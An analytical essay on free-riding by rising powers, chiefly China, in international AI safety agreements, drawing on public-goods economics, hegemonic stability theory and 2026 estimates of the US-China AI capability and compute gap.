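# Free-riding by rising powers and their inclusion in international AI safety agreements

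## Free-riding, rising powers and the present balance in AI

In an international AI safety agreement, states accept common duties to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control in advanced artificial intelligence. Proposals range from joint research to limits on how powerful a model a company may train. All of them require money, skilled staff and time, and the more demanding ones also require giving up a commercial or military advantage. The state that does the work bears these burdens, but much of the benefit goes to everyone. A model that refuses to help build a biological weapon protects people in countries that spent nothing on its safeguards. Governments therefore have a reason to let others go first. The problem is harder when a rising power, in AI mainly China, had little part in writing the existing rules and suspects that they exist to keep it in second place.

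### The basic terms

Economists call something a *public good* if no one can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A *club good* can also be shared without leaving less for others, but its owners can exclude outsiders, as the operators of a satellite network can. In AI, a published method for detecting deception in a model is a public good, while a private line on which five governments warn each other of accidents is a club good.

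*Free-riding* means enjoying a benefit that others pay for while contributing less than one's share. In a hypothetical example, a safety programme costs the state that runs it 10 and brings each of two states a benefit of 7. If only one state runs a programme, it loses 3 and the other gains 7. If both run programmes, each receives 14, spends 10 and gains 4. Yet each state does better without a programme whatever the other does, because it gains 7 instead of 4 if the other runs one, and gets 0 instead of −3 if the other does not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Blomquist and colleagues see it in AI safety, where a government may also fear that its rival will spend the money it saves on offensive capabilities.

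If the programme were instead worth 12 to the state that pays for it, that state would run it alone, and a neighbour's free-riding would irritate it but not stop it. So the presence of a free-rider does not by itself prove that a good will go unsupplied.

The *leading state* in a field has the greatest capability and the most influence over the field's rules. In AI, this is usually the United States. A *rising state* has growing relative capability but did not write the existing rules. China is the main example here, and India is one on a smaller scale.

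### Four kinds of conduct that pass for free-riding

In the simplest kind of free-riding, a government uses other countries' safety research but funds hardly any of its own. The research still gets done, but there is less of it. Countries can remedy this by sharing the costs more fairly, through an agreed scale of contributions or help for states that cannot pay, or a leading state may decide the work is worth funding anyway. Agreeing on a fair share is hard. Blomquist and colleagues recall that developing countries in the climate negotiations feared limits on emissions would hamper their growth, and that the UN climate convention came to include the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". By that standard, a poor country with no advanced AI developers might meet its obligations without spending anything on testing models.

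Racing ahead while others hold back is a different problem. If American companies delay a training run for six months to make it safer and Chinese companies press on, the Americans lose ground and the danger may arrive just as soon, which undoes the benefit of the delay. A subsidy will not fix this, because the racer wants to be ahead. The solution requires limits that bind both sides at once and a way for each to check on the other. Leading states race too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several views of the race, including Brundage's view that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

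A state that secretly exceeds a limit on training it has accepted calls for inspection and penalties, but a state that never signed has broken no promise, even if its conduct alarms the members. Inspection will be difficult in AI. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of the technology are so alike that monitors would have to pry into states' military and economic secrets.

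Finally, a state may be outside an arrangement because the members kept it out, which can look like refusal to an outside observer. In 2024 the United States, Britain and several other countries agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Wasil and Durgin (2024) noted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* that China was not part of the network and had not announced a formal institute. This does not show whether China declined to join or was never invited. If the members excluded a state, the remedy is to admit it on terms both sides can accept, because a penalty would punish that state for the members' choice. Some proposals exclude states deliberately, such as Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would enforce standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

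One state can do several of these things at once, so it matters how other governments classify its behavior. A government that gets this wrong may end up paying a state that is cheating or punishing one that would have joined an agreement.

### What an agreement might contain

The least demanding element is shared research. Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that a state can separate from work on capabilities, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms. They exclude research on alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend), since it requires advanced understanding of AI and may help a rival build a stronger model. Members could also promise money. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2023 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists,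 that asked leading developers to spend a third of their research and development budgets on safety.

Incident notification would require a government to tell the others when an AI system escapes control or when someone uses one in a serious attack. This costs little money, but it may mean disclosing embarrassing or secret information.

Common testing would go further, with members running the same evaluations on new models and exchanging the results. The Chinese and US governments have both favoured something similar. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government called for testing based on levels of risk, and in 2024 the US AI Safety Institute wanted partner countries to develop a "shared and interoperable suite" of evaluations. Even if members agreed on common tests, they would still have to decide who may see the results and what happens when a model fails.

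*Restraint*, meaning any measure that slows, limits or sets conditions on the development or deployment of advanced AI, is the most burdensome element. The 2023 statement proposed "red lines". A system that crossed one would have to be shut down at once, with all its copies, and developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators beforehand that their systems would not cross them. A member that accepts restraint gives up more than money, and the fear of a racing rival matters most here.

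### The United States and China in 2026

How much each side would give up depends on how far apart they are, and several groups try to measure that gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how long ago the *frontier*, the highest capability of the day, was at the follower's current level. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also estimates the lag in months, and includes tests that developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a separate measure for cyber tasks. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's computers. Bloomberg Intelligence compares raw test scores instead, in a report covered by The Business Times' *US lead in AI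 over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, general capability | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, nine benchmarks | May 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
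| Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model on LiveBench | October 2026 | 3 per cent of the score | The Business Times |

The open-weight figures compare ways of releasing a model, but they serve as a rough stand-in for a comparison between countries because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. In April 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The four-month figure also depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores many times from resampled test results, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the runs. If the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher, the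 lag is six months.

Even six may be too few. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that leading American companies sometimes do not release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

In the summer's only joint government test, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July 2026, on cyber tasks alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 set a record for open-weight models but fell well short of the leading American models at writing software exploits. CAISI based its estimate of K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave the estimate a wide margin of error.

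The Business Times reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world on LiveBench in September. In October, another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber measure. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, as export controls and a crackdown on *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another) put pressure on their developers.

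The gap in *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which draws on other researchers' estimates, put American computing power in 2026 at roughly 16 times China's and reported that, on compute alone, China should trail by about 13 months. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11 per cent of the world total, but it measures compute in gigawatts of power, which overstates China's share because its chips are less efficient. Both figures need care, because owning chips is not the same as using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad out of its Chinese total, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling closes much of the gap. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft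 and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Whether China is still a follower

Every frontier model since 2023 has been American on Epoch AI's index, but many observers doubt that the American lead is so clear. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Kimi K3's win over the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), judged K3 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that had been so lucrative for Anthropic. Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding software that developers train them to use. Gul, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), compares the breadth of the two industries, with three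 leading American companies facing a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones.

Estimates of the gap in percentages are less reliable than estimates in months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quoted Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence, using another test, still put the gap at about 9 per cent in May. A small difference in score can also correspond to a long delay. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese when Bloomberg announced its 3 per cent figure.

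In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks much of the argument is about anxiety. People in Washington point to China's engineers or its power stations, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. The size of the American lead matters because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. With a nine-month lead, the United States could slow down somewhat on its own, but without a lead it would need China to slow down too. Qian asked how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

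The evidence suggests that China remains a close follower at the AI frontier, roughly six to nine months behind. If it stays seven months behind a fast-moving leader, it is keeping pace but not catching up. "Rising" better describes its number of capable companies and its growing role in making rules, through talks with Washington and through WAICO, the intergovernmental AI body founded on China's initiative in July 2026.

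### Other rising states

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia matter more as customers, investors and sites for data centres than as builders of frontier models. The Emirates have trained their own models, but Falcon-40B, released in 2023, scored about 104 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4 that year. *Europe 2031* assumes that by 2031 countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11 per cent of world compute, twice Europe's share.

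Malaysia and Singapore already matter because most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia, chiefly in those two countries, according to 80,000 Hours. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. A bilateral limit on training between Washington and Beijing would also have to cover those data centres.

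## Hegemonic stability theory and what it predicts about rising states

An agreement that covered data centres in both Malaysia and the United States would need inspectors, tests and research, and some government would have to start paying for them before it knew whether the others would follow. The best-known theory of which government that will be is *hegemonic stability theory*. It holds that an open, orderly international system needs one dominant state, the *hegemon*, that is able and willing to sustain it. Economists and political scientists developed the theory in the 1970s to explain trade and money, so the evidence for and against it comes from tariffs, loans and exchange rates. Applying it to AI means arguing by analogy.

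### The case for a single leader

The economist Charles Kindleberger introduced the idea in *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the 1930s slump. He thought the slump was so deep and long because no country was in charge. Britain, worried about the pound and about jobs at home, "turned away from a leading world role" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1973), and the United States would not step in. Kindleberger concluded that "for the world economy to be stabilized, there has to be a stabilizer", and only one. According to the encyclopedia article *Charles P. Kindleberger*, he thought this country had to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, lend steadily when others stopped, keep exchange rates fairly stable, coordinate national economic policies and act as lender of last resort in a financial crisis.

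Kindleberger's reasoning rests on free-riding. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) explains that he saw a stable world economy as a public good. A small or medium-sized country is tempted to hold back because its own contribution will hardly change the result, and if every country is in that position, they all hold back. A hegemon gets enough of the benefit to make contributing worthwhile, and it is big enough for its contribution to decide the outcome. In a 1981 article on dominance and leadership, Kindleberger added that the world had more to fear from too many free-riders than from too much power. Political scientists developed the idea further, and Meardon describes a later essay by Kindleberger and F. Taylor Ostrander in which Kindleberger tried to reclaim it from them.

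Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, started from four goals of governments: income, growth, social stability and political power. Open trade brings the largest and most advanced economy more income, and faster growth as long as it keeps its technological lead. It also brings political power, because the leader can threaten to close its market, which would hurt it less than its partners. Foreign competition reduces social stability by forcing workers and capital to move between industries, but this affects a huge economy less than a small one because trade makes up less of it.

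Krasner thought a hegemonic state could "entice or compel" others to open their economies to trade. It can offer access to its market, withhold grants, or undercut a weaker country's exports elsewhere. Small countries would join readily because they gain so much from trade. He found medium-sized countries hard to predict. Large but less developed countries would probably refuse, because openness would disrupt them more and leave them more exposed to threats. Only overwhelming military superiority could force them to open.

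### Leaders that pay and leaders that collect

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) pointed out that scholars had conflated two theories. In the *benevolent* version, the leader provides a public good because it gains by doing so, and smaller states benefit while contributing little or nothing. In the *coercive* version, the leader uses its power to make others contribute, much as a government collects taxes.

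How a leader's decline affects a rising state depends on whether the leader is benevolent or coercive. A rising state can free-ride under a benevolent leader until the leader can no longer bear the burden of providing public goods, at which point the rising state may have to contribute. A coercive leader makes the rising state contribute until it is strong enough to refuse, so the leader's decline frees it from that burden.

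Nineteenth-century Britain behaved in both ways. It began lowering its own trade barriers in the 1820s, before any other state, and it used force to open India and parts of Latin America and Africa. Neither approach worked on the United States, which was then the rising state. The American economy was larger than Britain's by 1860, and Krasner judged that Britain lacked the resources to make the United States give up its tariffs. Later in the century the United States was free-riding in the plain sense. Its farmers sold cheap grain to Europe while it kept its tariffs, and Britain left its own market open and let its agriculture shrink.

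Theorists also disagree about what states want. Kindleberger assumed that all countries wanted a stable economy and that free-riding was the obstacle. Krasner and the political scientist Robert Gilpin gave more weight to security. Webb and Krasner explain that, on this view, a state may turn down an arrangement that makes it richer if a dangerous rival would gain even more. If Beijing thinks this way about AI, it could refuse an agreement that would make China safer if it helped a rival more, and reducing China's share of the burden might not persuade it to join.

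### Why small allies let the largest pay

Free-riding is easier to see in military alliances than in the world economy because each member's spending is public. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the United States carried so much of NATO's burden when the European members were much nearer the front line. They showed that ordinary self-interest could produce this pattern, which some observers had attributed to American moral superiority or irresponsible allies.

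Each ally counts the defence the others have already bought, and buys another unit only if that unit is worth more to it than it costs. Suppose a unit costs 10. A large ally values the first four units at 24, 18, 12 and 8, and an ally half its size values them at 12, 9, 6 and 4. Alone, the large ally would buy three units and the small one would buy one. In an alliance, the large ally still buys three, and the small one buys nothing because a fourth unit is worth only 4 to it. If they started with a fairer split, with two units from the large ally and one from the small, the small ally would drop its unit, because a third unit is worth only 6 to it, and the large ally would replace it. The pair also ends up with too little defence, because a fourth unit would be worth 12 to them together but neither will buy it alone.

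Real alliances are less lopsided than this. Free protection works like extra income, and a government may spend part of it on more defence. In an all-out war, the government may spend all of that income on defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation kept adding strength to its side.

In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, compared with 5.5 per cent for Germany, 3.3 per cent for Denmark and 1.7 per cent for Luxembourg. The United States accounted for about 60 per cent of NATO's output and about 71 per cent of its defence spending, according to totals calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures. Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7 per cent, but it was also holding on to its colonies, a benefit it did not have to share.

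Olson and Zeckhauser call an ally "large" if it places a high total value on the good, whether or not its citizens are rich. They noted that the burden would be very regressive if the largest member had a lower income per head than the smaller ones. A big, fairly poor country such as China could therefore have a reason to contribute while richer, smaller countries free-ride.

### How a leader's decline can end a free ride

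Whether a rising state has reached that point depends on the leader as well as on the rising state's own size. In another example, a safety programme costs 100 and is worth 300 to all countries combined. A leader that receives half the benefit, 150, pays the whole cost and still gains 50. The other countries free-ride, including a rising state that receives 10 per cent of the benefit.

Now the leader's share of the benefit falls to 30 per cent. The programme is worth 90 to it, so it would lose 10 by paying alone, and it stops. The rising state's share has meanwhile grown to 25 per cent. The programme is worth 75 to it, so it would also lose by paying alone. Together, however, they would gain 165 from a programme that costs 100. The leader would accept paying any amount below 90 and the rising state any amount below 75, so they could divide the cost in many ways. If they divide it in proportion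 to their benefits, the leader pays about 55 for a net gain of about 35, and the rising state pays about 45 for a net gain of about 30. The remaining countries, with 45 per cent of the benefit, still pay nothing.

So a rising state's free ride can end because the leader has declined, though the rising state's growth alone would not end it. If the leader still received 40 per cent of the benefit, or 120, it would keep paying for the whole programme, and a rising state with 25 per cent would have no selfish reason to help. Once the leader cannot pay alone, the programme fails if the rising state refuses to contribute. Paying can then be the rising state's better choice, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader has put up its 55, the rising state gains 30 by paying the rest and nothing by refusing.

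The bargain can still fail. Either state will hold back if it doubts that the other will pay, and each has a reason to understate how much it values the programme so that it pays less. The example also assumes that contributions add together, which is true of research budgets but not of every part of AI safety.

Snidal used similar reasoning against the theory. Both of its versions assume that states cannot act collectively, and he saw no good reason to assume this when a handful of large states each have enough at stake. He argued that a leader's decline may even leave the world better off, because the other states start to contribute. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive the leader's decline, but they found Snidal's argument for this ill-founded and built a different model to support the same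 conclusion.

Other critics doubted that open trade was a public good, since a country can keep another's products out. They also suspected that a hegemon could do better by exploiting its partners than by serving them. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* argues that these critics overstated their case, because a hegemon that cares about its long-term reputation has reason to restrain itself.

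In *The demand for international regimes*, Robert Keohane (1982) described the theory as the view that concentrated power in one state helps strong international rules to develop, then asked why states want such rules. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that institutions can outlast the leader that built them. Governments that deal with each other repeatedly stand to lose future gains if they cheat, and an institution helps them see who is cheating and makes further agreements easier to reach. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* combines this with Snidal's point in the idea of a "group hegemon", several great powers that stabilise the system together. On this account, joint strength is not enough, because without an institution these powers lack trust and reliable information and may back out when it suits them.

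Keohane's argument is only partly encouraging for AI. It works best where a leading state has already built institutions worth keeping, as the United States did for trade and money after 1945. AI safety has few such institutions beyond a young network of testing institutes, and China was not part of that network.

### What the historical record shows

Krasner tested the theory on trade from 1820 onwards. He measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income and how far trade stayed within regional blocs. He then compared openness with the relative size and wealth of the leading economies. The theory explained three of the six periods he studied.

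| Period | Leading state | Trade | Does the theory explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, in relative decline | Closing modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opening | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | United States, largest economy | Closing, sharply after 1930 | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opening | Yes |
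| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States, in relative decline | Still opening | Not fully |

The most instructive failure is the period between the world wars. The United States had the strongest economy in the world, but it was less dominant than Britain had been. Its share of world trade was only 26 per cent greater than the next largest country's, whereas Britain's lead in the late nineteenth century had been 100 per cent. The United States raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, and in 1933 President Roosevelt undercut an international monetary conference by taking the dollar off gold before it met. American leaders made little effort to open the world economy, though they might have lacked the power to do so anyway.

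Krasner's explanation was that policy lags behind changes in power. A century of protection had built up American industries that wanted tariffs, and congressional committees gave them easy access to the people who set the rates. In Britain, exporters and the bankers of the City of London had grown strong under free trade and kept the country committed to it long after Britain had lost its lead. Such policies usually changed only after a disaster. Famine in the 1840s helped end Britain's tariffs on grain, and the United States took up world leadership only after the Second World War.

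Webb and Krasner returned to the question in 1989, with more years of American decline to examine. The United States had produced 57.7 per cent of the industrialised countries' output in 1953 and about 40 per cent in 1970, after which its share levelled off. Its share of the world's monetary reserves had fallen from half in 1950 to 14 per cent in 1986. Yet trade kept growing faster than output, and net international bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. They concluded that the world economy had "remained too open" for it to be true both that stability requires a hegemon and that the United States had ceased to be one.

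They also considered three defences of the theory. Perhaps the United States was still a hegemon, since it remained by far the largest economy. Perhaps the effects of decline come late, although nobody had studied the delay systematically. Perhaps no crisis had been severe enough to test Kindleberger's claim. Each defence is reasonable on its own, but together they make the theory difficult to refute.

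Webb and Krasner preferred to defend the theory on security grounds, noting that the countries that opened their economies to each other after 1945 were on the American side in the Cold War. If those countries cooperated for that reason, their record is a poor guide to how China will behave, because the United States treats China as a rival and does not protect it.

### Between an old leader and a new one

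The political scientist Joseph Nye's 2017 essay *The Kindleberger Trap* revived interest in the interwar failure. While many commentators feared that China was too strong, Nye warned that it might also prove too weak or too reluctant to provide global public goods, and that the world could lose these goods if the United States stopped providing them before China began.

The cost-sharing example suggests that the trap has more to do with politics than with resources. A leader that still receives 30 per cent of the benefit can almost pay alone, and a partner with 4 per cent could close the gap. The programme fails if the leader thinks it is the rising state's turn to pay and the rising state disagrees.

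Rising states have reasons to think their turn to lead is still some way off. Randall Schweller discusses these reasons in *Russia in Global Affairs*, where he disputes the theory of change through war that Gilpin set out in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In that theory, states grow at different speeds, so a rising state's power grows faster than its *prestige*, meaning its reputation for power, and it demands more influence. The old leader can give way, but each concession strengthens the challenger and may endanger the leader's allies. If bargaining breaks down, one side starts a war over who will run the international system.

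Schweller finds it odd that the states doing best under an order should be the keenest to destroy it. He also thinks the theory overlooks that greater prestige brings greater duties, and that rising states often prefer to go without both. States that are gaining steadily tend to put off their demands, and become insistent only when they sense their growth is about to stall. "A rising China is a satisfied China," he writes. If Ahmed is right that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, this reasoning suggests that the Chinese government would demand more in AI talks, at least if it expects the lag to last.

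Schweller is sympathetic to China on free-riding, though Americans complain that it wants the privileges of power without the responsibilities. He points out that the United States took on those responsibilities only when it produced almost half of the world's output, many years after it had become the strongest country. He put China's share at roughly 8 per cent. The comparison is weaker in AI, where China is clearly second and trails the United States by months.

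In *After Unipolarity*, Schweller and Pu sort emerging powers into supporters, who help carry the burdens of the existing order; spoilers, who try to bring it down; and shirkers, who take its benefits and leave the work to others. They thought China was still choosing among several visions of world order. Kahler studied how Brazil, China and India behaved in economic negotiations and security agreements, and found moderate reformers that wanted more influence within existing bodies and guarded their freedom to set their own policies.

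These labels should not be applied to a whole country, because a government can support rules on one subject and shirk on another. AI also has so few international rules and institutions that it is not always clear what a supporter would be supporting. China's founding of WAICO could be an attempt to share the work of making rules or to build a rival to American leadership.

### Whether the United States will pay for AI safety

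There is little doubt about American capacity. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and public safety work is cheap by comparison. Chatham House notes that Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, while industry estimates put the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026. A hundred institutes on the British scale would cost little more than 1 per cent of that a year. Restraint would be a far greater sacrifice, because the United States could lose its lead.

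The United States is unwilling to act as the leader Kindleberger described. Chatham House sees no incentive for it to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, since it could regulate at home if it wanted to and currently prefers to shield the industry from any regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan takes that line, and President Trump has also tried to stop individual American states from passing their own AI rules. The United States has moved away from Kindleberger's role in other areas too, by withdrawing from the World Health Organization and climate accords and by cutting foreign aid.

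In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace of development. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace means and how outsiders could check that they were keeping to it. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to their coordination, make the agreement law so that no company could defect, and eventually take the approach abroad. Leicht thought that Trump was not interested and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. He also saw a risk that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

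Trump's statements support Leicht's view. He said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump promised to name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord may well improve safety inside those companies. But it is voluntary, with no legal penalty for companies that ignore it, and it gives foreign governments little reason to believe that American developers will hold back.

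In 2026 part of the AI industry asked for limits and the president refused. This does not quite match Krasner's account of the 1920s, in which entrenched industries stopped the state from leading. The AI industry was not united, however, and Leicht warned that if a single major developer refused to go along, almost as much risk would remain as before.

Some safety work will go ahead regardless. Singer thinks the companies see a slower pace as in their "enlightened self-interest", and a developer that makes its models more reliable also protects its own business. Like Portugal's defence budget, this spending gives the spender a benefit it need not share. It will probably address failures that hurt customers better than those that mainly hurt other people.

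The closest historical parallel is the United States of the 1920s, which had the means to lead but little desire to. The parallel suggests that it is premature, at least in these areas, to describe China as free-riding on the United States, which has so far provided little public money and few binding limits.

Krasner thought that states usually make dramatic changes only after a catastrophe, and Chatham House likewise expects that lasting AI governance may emerge only from a crisis that makes inaction plainly worse than cooperation. Singer similarly guesses that China, whose Foreign Ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering", may reconsider as its companies see more evidence of danger in their own models.

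In the meantime, American reluctance could have much the same effect as American decline. A government acts on the value it puts on safety, which may be lower than the true value. Suppose the programme in the example would bring the leader 150, but its government believes the figure is 90. It will refuse to pay the full 100, as the weaker leader did, but it might pay 55 if a rising state paid the rest. China's contribution could then be decisive well before China catches up, provided Beijing values the programme at more than its own share of the cost.

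## Which parts of AI safety invite free-riding

How much harm free-riding does depends on how states' efforts combine. A rising state can supplement a leader's contribution only if contributions add together. Efforts to guard dangerous models against theft don't add together in this way, because a thief needs only one careless developer to steal from.

### Three ways to combine effort

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good need not be the sum of what everyone contributes, as economists had traditionally assumed. Suppose three states make safety efforts of 9, 9 and 2. If the good is *additive*, the world gets 20. If it is a *best-shot* good, only the largest effort counts and the world gets 9. If it is a *weakest-link* good, only the smallest counts and the world gets 2.

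With an additive good, one more unit from any state raises the total by one. The state that provides it bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with two others, so it tends to provide too little. With a best-shot good, either of the states at 9 could cut its effort to zero and the world would still get 9. The state at 2 would have to raise its effort to 10 to make any difference. With a weakest-link good, each of the states at 9 wastes 7 units, and only the state at 2 can improve the result. That state cannot free-ride, because a surplus elsewhere cannot make up for its shortfall.

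Hirshleifer therefore expected undersupply to be much milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for this in laboratory experiments where players moved one after another.

Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied similar distinctions to global problems such as asteroids, disease and climate change. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains that one capable country could deflect an asteroid and would have reason to do so alone, whereas the climate depends on total emissions. Eradicating smallpox took every country's active cooperation and succeeded only because health workers contained the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and the article expresses doubt that the world could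 eradicate smallpox today.

The asteroid example is consistent with Hirshleifer, even though the best-shot good is supplied. Nearly every country free-rides, but one has so much at stake that it pays anyway. Best-shot goods may go unsupplied when no single country gains enough to cover the cost, or when two capable countries each wait for the other to act.

### Research, tests and warnings

The parts of AI safety differ in how efforts combine and in whether outsiders can share the benefit. The table's classification is approximate because most real cases are mixed.

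| Part of AI safety | How efforts combine | Can others exclude a free-rider? | Who pays | What a free-rider gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Best-shot for breakthroughs, otherwise additive | No | Whoever funds the research | Results without the research bill |
| Tests and evaluation methods | Mostly additive | Only from private tests and results | Whoever builds and runs the tests | Ready-made tests and free findings |
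| Incident warnings | Additive, with gaps where a state stays silent | Yes, if the channel is closed | The state that reports | Warnings from others while it hides its own accidents |
| Compute | Additive if pooled | Yes | The owner | Nothing, unless the owner grants access |
| Restraint | Weakest-link among states near the frontier | No | Each state that holds back | Lower risk and a chance to get ahead |
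| Security of model weights | Weakest-link among holders of similar models | No | Each developer | Savings on security |

Free-riding on published research does the least harm. Blomquist and colleagues class fundamental advances as best-shot goods, including advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification). Once one team makes such an advance, every developer can use it. The country that paid for it will usually want foreign developers to copy it, because an accident with a foreign model could hurt its own people too. The harm from free-riding is that the world does too little research.

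Testing methods are also easy to copy. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot exercise that the network of AI safety institutes ran with software from two members, Britain (Inspect) and Singapore (Project Moonshot). Other members could use these tools without having built them. Some of the work is additive, though, because testing a model properly in many languages takes people who know those languages and cultures. If a developer trains a model on the test questions, the model's score rises without the model becoming any safer or more capable, and the test becomes less useful to everyone. Members may therefore do better to publish their methods and keep the questions among themselves, as a club good.

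A state that reports an AI incident bears the embarrassment, while a free-rider receives other states' warnings without reporting its own incidents. Bucknall and colleagues say that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, and they want governments to agree on what counts as an incident and who should be told about it. If warnings are shared through a closed channel, members can exclude a state that never reports. But if a dangerous system is spreading across borders, failing to warn that state could also hurt the members, so they would probably warn it in the cases that matter most. The threat of exclusion is therefore more believable for routine reports.

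### Why free research does not guarantee safe use

A published method may be expensive to apply even if anyone can read it for free. A developer needs engineers who understand the method and computing time to adapt it to each new model, and may have to delay the model's release. Blomquist and colleagues note that this kind of expertise and institutional capacity is scarce, even where the knowledge is open to all.

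Suppose that applying a published method costs a developer 5, reduces its own expected losses by 3 and reduces everyone else's by 20. The total benefit would be 23, but a developer that counts only its own losses would not apply the method, because it would spend 5 to save 3. Governments would not change that decision by publishing more such methods.

Research can thus be a best-shot good while its use is a weakest-link good. The smallpox vaccine existed, for example, but people in every affected country had to receive it. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy AI needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring.

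For a weakest-link good, helping the weakest contributor can be the best use of money. In the example of 9, 9 and 2, if the two stronger states each transferred a little over 2 units of effort to the third, all three would contribute about 6.7, and the world would get more than three times the protection for the same total effort. This works when the weakest state lacks the means to do more, but not when it has the means and prefers to spend them on getting ahead.

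### Compute as a private good

Compute, unlike research, is what economists call a *private good*, because two users cannot run different jobs on the same chip at full speed at once and the owner can deny anyone access. Blomquist and colleagues put research money and skilled staff in the same category. A state without chips cannot free-ride on another state's data centre as it can on that state's published papers.

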